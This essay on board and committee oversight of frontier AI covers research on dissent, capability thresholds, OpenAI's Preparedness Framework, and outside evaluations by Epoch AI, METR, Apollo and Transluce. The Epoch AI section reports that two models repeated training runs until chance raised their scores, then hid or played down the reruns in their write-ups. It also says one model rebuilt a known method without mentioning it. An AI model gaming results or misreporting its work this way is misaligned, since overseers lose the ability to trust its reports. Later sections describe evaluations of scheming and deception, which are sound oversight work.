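A committee that has no doubter could appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the majority. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this role with sincere dissent in two 2001 papers, including *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*. In some groups, one person sincerely held a minority view. In others, the experimenters openly assigned someone to argue for that view. Sincere dissent led the other members to more original thoughts, while those who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for what they already believed. The researchers also tried three versions of the role, varying what the others knew about the advocate's real opinion, and sincere dissent did better than all three.

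Perhaps people don't feel they have to answer someone who is playing a part. But original thoughts are only loosely related to good decisions, and a committee would want to know whether dissent makes it more likely to be right.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start on the best option, and others were split. Groups tend to look for information that supports their favorite option, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

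In their later experiment, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. No member had enough information to identify the best one, so a group had to combine what its members knew. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one, but groups did better when their members disagreed at first, even if every member had started with a wrong choice.

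A doubter can therefore improve a decision while being mistaken, as Lord Cherwell did when his theory that the V-2 was a hoax led ministers to investigate flying bombs. In the experiment, disagreement gave people a reason to keep talking, which brought out facts that only one of them had. The exercises were short and the participants' careers didn't depend on the answer, so the results may not apply to a director who has raised the same objection at every meeting for three years. Still, the results favor recruiting someone who has real doubts over assigning the role to someone who doesn't.

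### Advisers who expect to be proved right

*Opinions as Incentives* (2009), by the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik, gives a different reason to want a doubter. In their model, a decision maker relies on an adviser who must work to find evidence. The two want the same outcome but start with different beliefs about the facts. Che and Kartik show that the decision maker is better off with an adviser who disagrees somewhat, because that adviser works harder to find evidence.

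In an invented example, a committee puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 50%, and a doubter on its staff puts it at 10%. A test would give the right answer 90% of the time. The committee's estimate would fall to 10% after a "safe" result and rise to 90% after a "dangerous" one. The committee thinks the two results are equally likely, so it expects its estimate to stay at 50% on average. The doubter puts the chance of a "safe" result at 82%, and so expects the committee's estimate to fall to about 24% on average.

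The doubter has a strong reason to run the test because they expect the result to persuade the committee. An adviser who shares the committee's opinion would value the test only because it might improve the decision. An adviser who starts at 90% also expects to be proved right, so they have the same extra motive as the doubter.

In the model, advisers can't forge evidence, but they can hide a result that goes against their view and claim to have found nothing. Suppose the committee thinks the doubter had a 60% chance of finishing the test and would conceal a "dangerous" result. It would then hear nothing 94% of the time if the AI model is dangerous and 46% of the time if it is safe, so silence should raise its estimate of the probability of danger from 50% to 67%. The doubter therefore has another reason to finish the test, because reporting nothing raises suspicion.

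But the committee has still lost information. It would be at 90% if it knew about a "dangerous" result, and would stay at 50% if it knew that nobody had finished the test. It can't tell these cases apart, so it is stuck at 67%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

A committee can prevent most of this by requiring staff to register every test before it begins and to send the results to all members at once. Doubters could still propose tests they expect to support their view, but they couldn't hide the results.

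### Capability thresholds as a bargain

Disagreement about the future can also make an agreement easier to reach, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the believers on a committee want a precaution that means losing 20 units of value now, and a doubter thinks the danger will never arrive. The believers could instead propose a halt that means losing 100 units, but only if a model reaches a stated level of ability. If the doubter puts the chance of that at 2%, he expects to lose 2 units, which is much better than risking a vote on the 20-unit precaution. A believer who puts the chance at 50% expects to lose 50 units but also expects the halt to prevent something far worse, so both can sign.

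A capability threshold is a bargain of this kind, but if the level is vague, the doubter can later deny that any model has reached it. Members may also take a test less seriously once a model passes it, as the biosecurity forecasters perhaps did.

A less obvious weakness is preparation. Safeguards for a very dangerous model take time to design, so the work has to start before the model exists. If that work costs 5 units, they are spent whether or not the model is ever built. To the doubter, that is more than twice the expected cost of the promise. Someone who thinks a level is unreachable will therefore readily agree to act if a model reaches it, but will see no reason to prepare.

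One way to gain time is to set an earlier threshold that requires a report but not a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes this for a hypothetical project run by the US government. Technical staff would report to a board on a regular schedule, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list. The reporting threshold would be well below the one for a pause.

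Hastings-Woodhouse would also give the board binding authority and give staff a dissent channel that must resolve concerns, not just record them. For emergencies, the proposal borrows from CRITIC, a US intelligence system set up in 1959 to rush urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar system could have helped OpenAI's safety committee on the day of the June alert.

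### What OpenAI did when Astra reached "critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, offers a test of such a bargain. In cyber operations, its highest level, "critical", means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework called for OpenAI to stop further development once a model reached that level but described no safeguards or security controls for such a model. OpenAI intended to write them in a later update, before they were needed.

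When OpenAI announced its slowdown in training on August 18, 2026, it promised new safeguards and a revised framework. It then designated Astra critical while the old framework was still in force. Its measures for Astra included isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights, and more monitoring. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising these measures "at the moment of need".

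The threshold probably did some good, because a written level called "critical" made it hard to treat the model as just another release. The break-in at Hugging Face had come to light a month earlier, though, so OpenAI might have slowed down anyway. The framework hadn't settled how much protection would be enough to start again. OpenAI had to work out that standard under poor conditions, with its largest training run on hold and a new product waiting. The run resumed ten days after the announcement.

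OpenAI may have left the gap because its staff thought the critical level was far away, which would fit the bargain's weakness. A more defensible explanation is that safeguards are hard to design for a model nobody has seen, and rules written in 2025 might have been wrong for Astra. But this doesn't excuse the whole gap, because engineers could have specified ordinary security measures at the time, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

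The promise had also become weaker. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the EU. OpenAI can face penalties under California's law if it breaks this framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework leaves out the commitment to stop development at the critical level and applies mostly to models that outsiders use. A committee that accepts a threshold as a compromise should check which document contains it and what happens to a company that ignores it.

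### Epoch AI's test of automated research

A threshold also needs a test that both sides take seriously. Asking members beforehand how far a result would change their estimates helps to choose such a test, as well as to expose anchoring. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, put this question to experts and superforecasters who were estimating the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. The experts' median estimate would rise to 20.5%, and the superforecasters' to 18%, if AI systems beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. Neither group thought it would learn much from seeing AI beat people at the day-long tasks in a benchmark called RE-Bench, because many of them already expected that by 2027. Paying for the day-long test would therefore probably do little to settle a board's disagreement.

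In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on a test of the more useful kind in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. It measured their work against a recent human paper that neither model had seen. That paper covered SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. The models had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

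Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown. Even that gain seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. A director who reads a research summary should therefore ask whether a person has checked it, particularly if the model that did the work also wrote the summary.

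A capability skeptic could fairly cite this as evidence that AI can't yet run a research project alone. But it is only one task, and SDPO is a hard comparison because it worked, when most human ideas fail too. To interpret the 15%, a board would want to know how often a human team with the same chips and the same existing method would produce anything as good.

The test also went out of date quickly. Before the write-up was finished, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and searched the starting code for the name. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up on it. Both still fell short of the original, which suggests that carrying out an idea remains difficult for them. But the test can't show whether a model could have invented a method that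 was in its training data, so each repeat needs an idea the models have not seen.

Epoch AI has since tested models on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its own index of AI capabilities. Neither test measures how much faster people work with a model's help, and a company could speed up a great deal without handing a single project over to a model. Measuring that speedup requires access to the company.

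### What METR could see at Anthropic

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did so well that METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time and more information from Anthropic before saying so with confidence.

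Testing a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no such test could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem began much earlier in development. Safety also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which an outsider with only a copy of the model can't inspect. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies, with the same access as employees.

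Even a reviewer who only reads the company's documents can be useful by checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but its own tests of the model supported the company's conclusion.

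In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's reports. The terms were stricter when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed, for METR, another part of Anthropic's safety case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

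*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to models. On November 5, METR published its findings from about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

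The estimate is rough. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. METR also worked from records and conversations and did not try the unreleased models itself. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which shows that feeling faster is a poor measure of a company's progress.

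Together, Epoch AI's test and METR's assessment mostly resolve one argument between doubters and believers. Models did badly when they had to run a research project alone, but a company whose researchers used them still moved about twice as fast. A committee that asks only whether AI can "automate research" could get a correct "no" and miss the acceleration.

The same assessment shows how easily a threshold can lead to a dispute over small numerical differences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but concluded that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version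 of its report that the true figure was plausibly above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. When estimates are this uncertain, a company can stay just below a threshold for a long time. A board could require a report as soon as the plausible range includes the threshold, since a false alarm would do little harm.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still give its main conclusions and mark where a redaction mattered. So readers know that evidence is missing, which is better than the silence in Che and Kartik's model, but they can't judge which conclusion it supports.

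In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of December 4. He declined to hand over the unredacted report and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Without that report, a member of Parliament who doubts the finding can only decide whether to trust METR.

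Anthropic's reason for secrecy does not apply to its own directors, because they are not going to help a competitor. Any company that gives outside evaluators access could let them brief its board in full, without managers in the room. A director who doubts the technology's power would then see evidence that can't be made public.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group has an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

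NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators and deserves some credit for letting them in voluntarily.

An evaluation's scope determines what a director could learn from it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will spend four months examining models during training, testing and use inside the company. They want to know whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. This is close to what OpenAI's safety committee needed to know before July. If the team finds nothing,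 that will be evidence only about the models and activities it was allowed to see in those four months.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller job. Over six weeks, Transluce's staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). They could tell the board that a reassuring test result deserves less trust than it gets. But they might never see a security log while reviewing those tests, so they could do excellent work and still miss another alert like the one in June.

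Four teams asking different questions are closer to the independent members in the voting example than five directors who received the same management briefing. They are not fully independent, because OpenAI agreed to the scope of every assessment and could have steered all four teams away from the same problem. Apollo Research has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Directors should ask every team what it requested but did not get.

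Before the evaluators' reports arrive, committee members should write down which findings would make them delay a model. A member who expects the evaluators to find nothing alarming has little reason to refuse.
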